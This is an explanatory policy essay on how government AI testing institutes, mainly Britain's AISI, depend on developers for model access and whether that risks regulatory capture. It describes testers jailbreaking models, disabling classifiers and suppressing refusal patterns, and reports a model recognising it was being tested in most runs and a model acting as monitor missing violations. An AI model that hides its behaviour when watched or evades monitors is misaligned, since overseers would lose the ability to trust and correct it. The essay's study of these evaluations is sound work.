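# How governments can work with AI companies on safety testing without being captured by them

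## Why government testers depend on AI developers, and what regulatory capture means

Governments in several countries now test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests, called safety evaluations, measure whether a model can do dangerous things or tends to do them, and whether the safeguards around it hold. The companies that train the models are called developers, and the most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for this work in November 2023. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, a centre in the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice and is now CAISSI. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety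 Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with such an institute or something close to it. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers.

A toy inspector can buy the toy in a shop, but anyone who wants to test a frontier model before its release has to go to the developer, and where no law compels access, the developer sets the terms. The worry is that this dependence gives a few companies power over the tests, what the testers publish and eventually the law. Political scientists and economists call this result regulatory capture, and they have argued for half a century about how to recognise it.

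### What a tester has to ask for

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with waiting until launch to test a model. The public product has guardrails that hide what the model could do without them. Query limits can leave testers with too few results to draw sound statistical conclusions. Testers also discover any dangerous ability only when the public already has it. Pre-release access, which lets outside testers use the model before launch, avoids these problems, but its depth varies widely.

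With black-box access, the tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With grey-box access, the tester can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or some of the numerical signals (activations) that pass between its layers. With white-box access, the tester can see all of the internals, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

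When a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily, a tester with black-box access can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or has been trained to withhold it. The tester can rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or try known tricks for getting past refusals ("jailbreaks"). One success shows that the model has the knowledge, but repeated failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because no tester can try every possible input and the result depends heavily on the tester's skill. If the model answers an average of once in every 10,000 attempts, a tester who sends the request 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals, yet a million such requests after launch would produce about 100 answers.

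A developer can make this kind of testing much more informative without giving the tester access to the model's internals. It can provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, so that the tester gets an answer and can judge its quality. It can show the raw reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its answer, which may contain a workable method followed by a refusal. It can also switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, so that the tester can tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a classifier. Charnock and colleagues still count all of this as black-box access, since the tester only sends queries.

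With grey-box access, the tester can see from the probabilities how likely the model is to start answering, even if it never does so in a thousand tries. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, until it stops refusing and its underlying ability shows. White-box access also lets the tester read and change the model's internal states as it runs. Testers can look for internal patterns associated with honesty or lying, or suppress the pattern associated with refusal and see what the model produces. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that input-output testing had missed. Failing to find an ability with these methods is still weaker evidence than finding one, but it is much stronger evidence than a thousand refusals.

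The labels for types of access are not fully settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with training data, source code, documentation, logs and records of how the company is organised. A statement that a government had "black-box access" therefore does not establish whether it had the model without refusals that it needed to answer the question in the example. It is better to ask for a list of what the government could access.

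Testers need information from the developer as well as access to the model. The developer knows what dangerous material went into the training data, what instructions the deployed model will run under, which incidents it has tracked and the results of its own tests. Those results are especially important because a developer may report only the scores it got with safeguards switched on. For the model in the example, those scores would show a refusal but not the underlying ability. Developers can disclose very little. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation was useful, but METR could not check it as it could have checked the results themselves.

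Testers also depend on developers for time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of two Anthropic models released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or repeat failed runs. Longer access delays the launch, and because developers keep changing the model, the version tested may differ from the one the public gets. The computing power for testing, or compute, also tends to come from the developer, since the model usually stays on the developer's servers and the tester connects to it there.

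Developers have real reasons to limit testers' access. Someone who can read a model's output probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest tester who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Guarding against these risks takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, most of them routine in other industries, could deal with most of the risk. But a developer with something to hide would give a government the same reasons as a developer with trade secrets to protect. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside access currently depends on the developer's discretion, is often limited to black-box queries, and is only rarely available more than a few weeks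 before launch.

### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This kind of dependence does not by itself meet that definition. If a government runs a poor test because it hired the wrong people, that is not capture, because industry influence didn't cause the failure. If a company persuades a ministry to adopt a better test, that isn't capture either, because the public benefits.

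The idea of regulatory capture is usually traced to the economist George Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that his 1971 article never used the phrase. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He argued that an industry with political power would want rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, while a rule that keeps newcomers out protects existing firms. America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate licences while the number of licensed carriers fell. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served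 two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

In all these cases, established firms gain from more regulation. In AI, the charge is that large developers welcome licences and compulsory tests because start-ups cannot afford them. Capture can also produce rules that are too weak or that nobody enforces. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call this corrosive capture and think it is now probably much more common in the United States than capture that creates barriers against rivals.

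After Stigler, the theory became more exact about how influence works. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed three-tier models, in which a legislature relies on an agency to learn what a company knows about itself. The company can then gain by getting the agency to keep quiet. A government testing institute is in the agency's position. The review also covered the revolving door (the movement of staff between a public body and the companies it examines), lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure. But Dal Bó judged empirical work on the causes and consequences of capture to be scarce, and Moss and Carpenter, who quote him, thought this was still broadly true when they wrote.

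*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) makes this lack of evidence its main complaint. Scholars often saw who gained from a rule and concluded that the winner must have obtained it through influence. They often cited an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new railway commission. Olney predicted that the commission would in time become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter is evidence only of what Olney expected, not of what the commission did. Another supposed classic is the refusal of federal radio regulators to widen the broadcast band in 1927. When researchers went back to the record, they found that listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision as the broadcasters.

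The book's definition of regulatory capture is stricter than most. Regulation must move away from the public interest and towards the industry's "consistently or repeatedly", so one concession over a test date would not qualify. The shift must also happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself", a phrase New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes from the book.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the loss caused by industry influence. The regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some threshold. Capture is weak if B − K − C still reaches it, and strong if it does not. They suspect that most regulators suffer at most from weak capture, which calls for repair rather than abolition. The same reasoning applies to safety testing. A week-long test that finds two flaws, which the developer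 then fixes, has done some good even if the developer chose the week. But the test does more harm than good if ministers treat its limited results as proof of safety and drop a law they would otherwise have passed.

### Influence without bribes

Two forms of capture matter most for a body that investigates. Information capture, as the legal scholar Wendy Wagner first described it, happens when companies bury an agency in complex submissions that the law obliges it to consider. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) discusses both this and another scholar's account of a subtler form, in which an agency acting in good faith depends on information from the companies it oversees and lacks the means to examine it sceptically. A testing institute that receives a yes-or-no attestation about a company's internal results is in that position, even if it has been careful and nobody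 has lied to it.

Kwak writes about cultural capture, in which regulators come to believe sincerely that what suits the industry suits the public. ProMarket's summary of his argument mentions group identification (the readiness to accept views from people who seem to be on one's own side) and status, and his account also includes relationship networks. His examples come from American banking. In the 1990s a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied. Twenty-five states backed the customer, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. In 2003 the same agency proposed to override more state law. It received over 2,700 comment letters and kept the core of its plan, although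 most of the individually written letters were hostile.

Kwak still hesitates to call this capture outright. Reasonable people could argue at the time that uniform rules would make credit cheaper, and a bad outcome does not prove that the decision was bad when officials made it. But he thinks it needs explaining why officials so often decided doubtful cases in the banks' favor. Daily contact may be part of the explanation. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, used the phrase "cognitive capture" for supervisors who slip into solving problems with a bank instead of enforcing the rules on it. An AI testing institute and a developer also solve problems together when their work goes well, so this form of capture will be hard to distinguish from success.

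### What experts on AI policy have seen

Wei and colleagues provide the closest look at these channels in AI. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The experts came from Congress, universities, research organisations, think tanks and a foundation. Most were American, but three interviews were with people in EU civil society and one was in Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in current AI policy.

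| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and compute steer university research | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical or social prestige | 7 |
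| Media capture | Companies influence policy through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money or favours for officials and candidates | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay or disrupt formal processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send more material than officials can assess | 1 |

The channels at the top of the table influence what officials know and think about, and money for politicians ranks well below them. Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door. Some thought it wasn't a big problem yet, while others expected the problem to grow once there were rules to interpret. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when hardly anyone outside the industry had credible expertise. Most interviewees feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed using AI policy against competitors, and one of them dismissed Stigler's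 scenario, saying it "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

Most of the interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured, although many disliked the amount of influence they saw. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debates are still going on. There was also little agreement on what regulation should achieve, which makes it harder to judge whether it has been captured. The experts named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in nearly all the interviews (15 of 17). These counts show what a small group, partly recruited through personal referrals, mentioned after reading a list. They do not measure how much any channel of influence changed a decision. The questions were about lawmaking in general, and the American institute did not sign its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until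 later, in August of that year. The study is useful for identifying where influence on testers might come from, but it has almost no evidence on whether that influence has worked.

### The case for working closely with developers

A government that doesn't cooperate with AI developers can't test their models before launch or get versions that don't refuse requests, so it will miss dangerous abilities that a tester working with the developer would have found. Araujo and colleagues call collaboration essential because it lets governments and companies put guardrails in place before the public has the model. Cooperation also helps prevent false alarms. A tester with little time and no context can overrate a danger, and a developer who sees the draft report can point out the mistake.

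Limited money and staff also make government testers depend on developers. In 2024 the American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million, while the British one, by far the richest, had around £100 million and dozens of researchers. Institutes of that size could hardly work out from outside what a developer's own staff can quickly explain. Wei and colleagues, who study regulatory capture, consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly where it helps officials understand the technology better.

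The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose theoretical analysis Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that in very complex fields even regulators who pursue only the public interest will rely on industry for information, and their decisions will look friendly to industry as a result. That may be the best outcome available if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. The fact that AISI or CAISI gets its models from the companies it tests is therefore not enough to show that it has been captured.

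Companies also have less reason to consult lawyers before answering questions from a body that cannot fine anyone or stop a release. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes keep to research, standards and cooperation, and advise the other agencies that handle enforcement. This is a strong argument as far as access is concerned, but it depends on another agency having the power to enforce. In a country with no binding rules for frontier models, there may be no such agency for the institute to advise.

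### Does voluntary access take the place of law?

A voluntary agreement is a deal on access that no law requires and that the developer can leave. Araujo and colleagues report a concern that such deals may reduce the appetite for effective regulation, but they give no evidence that this has happened. Yew and Judge (2025) develop the concern into a full argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, where they compare safety measures to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that a larger fire has nothing left to feed on. In the same way, companies that adopt voluntary tests and safety policies can give lawmakers the impression that the risks are already being addressed.

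Yew and Judge describe a loop. Developers present evaluations as rigorous enough for the public to rely on, which makes voluntary promises of the form "if a model reaches this level, we will add these safeguards" look sufficient. The same developers present the science of evaluation as too young for law. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of AI risk evaluation was "nascent" and that government should work on maturing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, that the youth of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Government institutes and university grants then go into improving the science, which gives the voluntary system more authority and delays legislation further. Yew and Judge add that Britain's institute often published neither its results nor whether companies had acted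 on them, so outsiders could not check what the arrangement had achieved.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* interprets the US government testing institute's agreements with developers as a sign that the government had been persuaded to regulate in step with the industry. Yet in the same period, it points out, large parts of the industry fiercely fought a California bill to require documentation and review for a narrow class of advanced models.

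These examples show that developers used the immaturity of evaluation to argue against early or detailed law, but not that any legislature held back because a testing institute existed. Showing that would require a case in which lawmakers had the votes or the intention to pass a bill and dropped it because of voluntary testing, and neither work offers one. The developers' argument may also be partly correct, since a law that fixed the tests of 2023 in place would have become outdated. Yew and Judge claim only that the safety measures can serve a second purpose, not that they are ineffective. By the standard that Carpenter and Moss apply to railways and radio, it is plausible but unproven that voluntary access has displaced law.

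The opposing view is that testing builds the knowledge needed to write good laws. Officials who have tested a dozen models know which requirements would catch a dangerous one and which would only add paperwork, and Araujo and colleagues see a case for putting that expertise and the power to regulate in one agency. Europe offers some support for this view, since its code of practice asks developers for outside evaluations, with appropriate access and time, and so has turned a voluntary practice into an expectation backed by law. But the EU was already working on its AI Act in 2021, two years before the first institutes were founded, so it is a poor test of whether voluntary access weakens the will to legislate.

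Expertise does not always make legislation more likely. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staffer, thought that more technical knowledge in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could reflect sound judgement or cultural capture, and the outcome alone would not show which. The same person said that companies like to fight "in the … technical weeds", where they have more data than anybody else. Testing will help lawmaking more where the results reach legislators and the testers are free to displease a developer. If a developer can end the access, keep the results private and release the model regardless, officials learn a great deal but the public benefits little. The displacement argument is strongest in such arrangements, and the terms of each arrangement determine whether it is one of them.

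### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

1. Can the developer refuse or limit access? A tester who needs the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, even if nobody ever makes a threat.
2. Who pays for staff and compute? Kwak's worst offender among the American bank regulators drew fees from the banks it supervised, and seems to have courted them with the promise of lax rules.
3. Where do staff come from, and where do they go? Few people can test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or could earn more by joining one.
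4. Who decides what is published? The power to delay, redact or veto a report lets a developer manage information without touching the test.
5. What must follow a bad result? The answer may be a halt to the release, a repair and a second test, a notice to a regulator, or nothing at all.

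## Britain: early access by voluntary agreement

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so every test it has run before a release has depended on the developer's consent. The leading developers consented for most of AISI's first three years. In September 2026 the White House asked two of them to stop, and one appears to have done so.

### From Bletchley to the memoranda

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published a few days earlier, describes how officials had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. At Bletchley, the leading developers and a group of governments agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. They set no deadlines and no penalty for refusing.

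In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not let AISI test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to satisfying a separate tester in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. The companies had made so few specific promises that this is hard to call a broken one, but AISI could do nothing about the lack of access. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five unnamed models that were already publicly available.

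Access improved that summer, when Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before its release. The government later signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). None is legally binding, and much of their content concerns economic growth, public services and scientific research. On safety, Anthropic agreed to keep working with AISI on what models can do and the security risks they pose. OpenAI agreed to share more technical information. Google DeepMind made the most detailed offer, which included joint publications and access to its proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research.

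The memoranda do not specify how many days AISI gets with a model, which version it receives, whether it may publish over a developer's objection, or what a developer must do after a bad result. They also combine access for testing with the government's requests to the same company for investment and help with public services. This gives the ministry a reason not to complain if a model arrives late.

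### Two tests, from delivery to publication

AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and attacked its built-in safeguards, which AISI found it could routinely get round. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the two institutes published their report on 19 November, so people were using the model before they could read the findings. The testers cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

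That result did not mean Anthropic should have held the model back. Testers were breaking the safeguards of every comparable model at the time, and a model that cannot do much harm does not need strong safeguards. But the decision was entirely Anthropic's, and the arrangement did not require it to explain to AISI why the release was acceptable.

By 2025 the access was much deeper. From May of that year AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, first for ChatGPT Agent and then for GPT-5. According to OpenAI, AISI received prototypes of safeguards that the public never saw, helpful-only versions of the models, and the reasoning of the monitoring models that screen for dangerous requests. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that the testers could attack the remaining ones separately. AISI sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the problems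 by changing its software and others by retraining its classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies.

Few outside testers could have done this. AISI could examine each layer of defence by itself and then combine the weaknesses, whereas a tester who faces several layers at once has to beat all of them to learn anything about the last one. The work also went on for months, while outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the fullest public description of the work came from the company under test, which chose what to include.

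The wider record is good, as far as outsiders can see. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, citing the science department's annual report. Some of these flaws could have helped people develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. Other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. When AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI, the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, described its job as working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). However, a count of vulnerabilities found does not show how many a developer left open at launch, which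 a legislator would need to know to judge whether voluntary fixes are enough.

### Money, staff and a new home in government

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister, abolished the department and moved AISI into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On 30 November 2026, the footer of the web page that carries the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed AISI in the old department.

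The move brings AISI's findings closer to the person who can act on them, but it also brings AISI closer to politics. Until the end of September 2026, Dr Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. As adviser she worked on economic growth as well as security, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes Narayan thanking her for establishing "AI Growth Zones across the UK". She was therefore helping to run the body that examines AI companies while also helping the government to attract AI investment. Most regulators of dangerous industries try to keep those two jobs separate, though her holding both is not evidence that she softened a finding.

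Taxpayers pay for AISI's staff and running costs, although companies contribute to a research fund it runs. Its current budget is hard to determine. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. But that money also covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement does not give AISI's share. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, reports that AISI has over a hundred technical experts, compared with dozens of researchers in 2024.

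AISI pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, but it has recruited well. Many of its senior people used to work at the companies it tests. Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, AISI's first chair, was a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, and he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build such models. Leung later took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, alongside new posts as AISI's vice-chair and as a security adviser to the government.

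The most prominent person to move in the other direction was Sunak, who became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. He said he would give the fees to charity, and the body that then vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company.

AISI's staff are civil servants, so the general rules on outside appointments apply to them. Officials may need permission for a new job for up to two years after they leave, and their department can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. These rules deal with people who sell their contacts or inside knowledge. They do little about a tester who still works at AISI and hopes a developer will hire her next year. Making the rules much stricter would also make recruitment harder, because a researcher who faces two years out of the field may decide never to join the government.

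### The interruption of autumn 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official gave two reasons for the request: Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

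Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It had not given AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. The company had announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. It is not clear from these accounts whether OpenAI held anything back.

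The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", without naming them.

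AISI probably went without Mythos 5.1 for longer than the 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give for the interruption. Their figure is the time between the two newspaper reports, and Anthropic had withheld the model before the first one. Even 17 days would be serious for an institute that often has only a week or two to test a model before launch.

Nobody has suggested that Anthropic wanted to avoid a British test. In September, the month of the White House request, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier". But the US government, which had far more power over the company than Britain did, changed the terms. Most discussions of voluntary access leave out this risk because they consider only whether a developer will keep its word to one government. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI gave Britain nothing to enforce, and the dispute ended when the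 US government reversed its position.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 about companies that use AI to build their next AI models. The next day he told a parliamentary committee about the four-page letter and published it. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read out its central judgement that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although the directors called themselves highly uncertain. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that they also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

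The details in the letter show how much AISI now learns from developers. *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a summary on the German blog ai-monitor, lists many of them. OpenAI estimated that for every day one of its researchers works, AI agents do almost six eight-hour days of work under that researcher's direction, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags around 100,000 of their transcripts, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

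AISI could not have measured any of this by sending questions to a finished model, but it could test some things itself. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When the same model checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

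AISI's directors reported these findings to the prime minister even though they are awkward for the companies. The letter is some evidence that dependence on developers has not made AISI timid, but it is not decisive, because part of the industry wanted governments to hear this message. Burnham told the committee that people in the leading laboratories had been calling for intervention. A better test of AISI's independence would be whether it discloses a finding that a developer has asked it to withhold, but outsiders would rarely know about such a case.

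The letter also exposed a weakness in pre-release testing. According to ai-monitor, AISI's directors explained that developers use their most capable models internally for months before any state tester gets access, and may never release some of them. If a model can do damage while writing its successor's code, a test shortly before public launch comes too late. The memoranda do not oblige developers to show AISI a model when internal use begins. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, covers what developers could do about the automation of AI research and what evidence would help governments follow it, but AISI can only request that evidence.

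Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, who he suggested might work inside the laboratories, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. For now, though, he has "asked" companies to be transparent and is "offering" them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation, according to his office. Nothing in its announcement would compel a developer to hand over a model.

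### Have ministers proposed legal powers?

The powers they have do not give AISI a general right to test models before release. The government came closer under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, when it agreed that Britain needed AI-specific law and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But this was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers.

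By November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer Breese quotes, thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also has no bearing on access, since most of the models AISI tests come from American companies.

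Pressure for emergency powers was growing at the same time. In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords wanted ministers to be able to shut down dangerous systems. Ministers were also exploring powers that month to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

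On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers the security of essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose in modest terms, as helping the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as much broader, allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests and punish those who refuse.

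The two descriptions are compatible if the clause gives ministers wide discretion and leaves the details for later. Smith, who opposes the clause, complains that Parliament had little time to examine it. She says a developer would come within the law as a critical supplier, for instance because an energy company or a data centre used its model. A new model that nobody in Britain uses yet might therefore fall outside the power.

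The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later, the prime minister's office was still promising that the government would pass the bill and was planning a further amendment on government services.

A committee of MPs wants much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British law, including no statutory power to obtain models, no power to stop a deployment, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and weak controls on the use of models inside companies before release. The MPs praise AISI's work and want to protect the cooperation behind it. But they point out that cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of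 incidents, or settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Their last point matters even if access never fails again. On the day AISI's renewed access became public, Narayan's advice to developers about systems they could not adequately control was "do not release the system", but he had no power to order it. In the same speech he praised the factory inspectors Parliament created in 1833, arguing that earlier laws had achieved little without a state able to enforce them. Those four inspectors could enter a factory without the owner's permission. AISI has the expertise Narayan admired in them but no equivalent right of entry.

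### Would compulsion get more than goodwill?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, argued in 2024 that voluntary access was too weak a basis for public safety. It wanted AISI to become part of a wider regulatory system, with powers to obtain models and information and to keep unsafe products off the market. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes going further and making AISI itself the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models.

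The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier AI but opposes that step. It argues that AISI should be an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, because regulatory powers would threaten its status as a trusted adviser. A company that switches off its defences one at a time for a friendly tester, as OpenAI did, may give a regulator only what the statute lists. The law can require a company to hand over a model and documents, but it is much harder to require its engineers to mention a weakness nobody has asked about.

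Britain's experience gives some support to each side of this argument, but it is not yet a good test because AISI has never had the power to compel anyone. Goodwill produced very little in the first months after Bletchley and a great deal by 2025. The improvement came as AISI built a skilled team and useful tools, which suggests that developers cooperate more when the tester has something to offer them. But governments were also threatening to legislate during this time, and companies may give generous access partly because they hope to avoid a law. Nobody can tell from the British record how much of the goodwill would survive without that threat.

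Smith raises a different concern. Britain depends on foreign models, and companies might launch them later there, or not at all, if the law became burdensome. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law during this time, so compulsory testing cannot explain its 7%. The EU's higher figure fits her argument better, but the gap is only four percentage points, and other European rules could account for it.

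A British statute would not necessarily have ended the dispute over Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations, so a duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would not yet have applied. Under a broader duty, Britain would have been demanding the model while the United States was asking Anthropic to wait. The committee of MPs acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could threaten to keep a company out of its market, but excluding Anthropic during a security review in Washington might have hurt British users more than the company.

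A legal duty would be more useful in an ordinary disagreement, where a developer wants to sell a model in Britain but does not want to give AISI the helpful-only version, or another two weeks to test it. Parliament could give a separate regulator the power to demand either, and let AISI remain the technical adviser that the Tony Blair Institute wants it to be. Developers could then keep working with AISI as they do now, but a refusal would have consequences.

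Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. Among other things, they want it to help British firms that test and certify AI become trusted providers. The government thinks this domestic industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise that this role would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. It would also give AISI a new group of companies to please. An institute that promotes British testing firms, and helps write the requirements that others use to certify them, would find it harder to announce that one of them had done a bad job.

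## The United States: voluntary testing by a small federal centre

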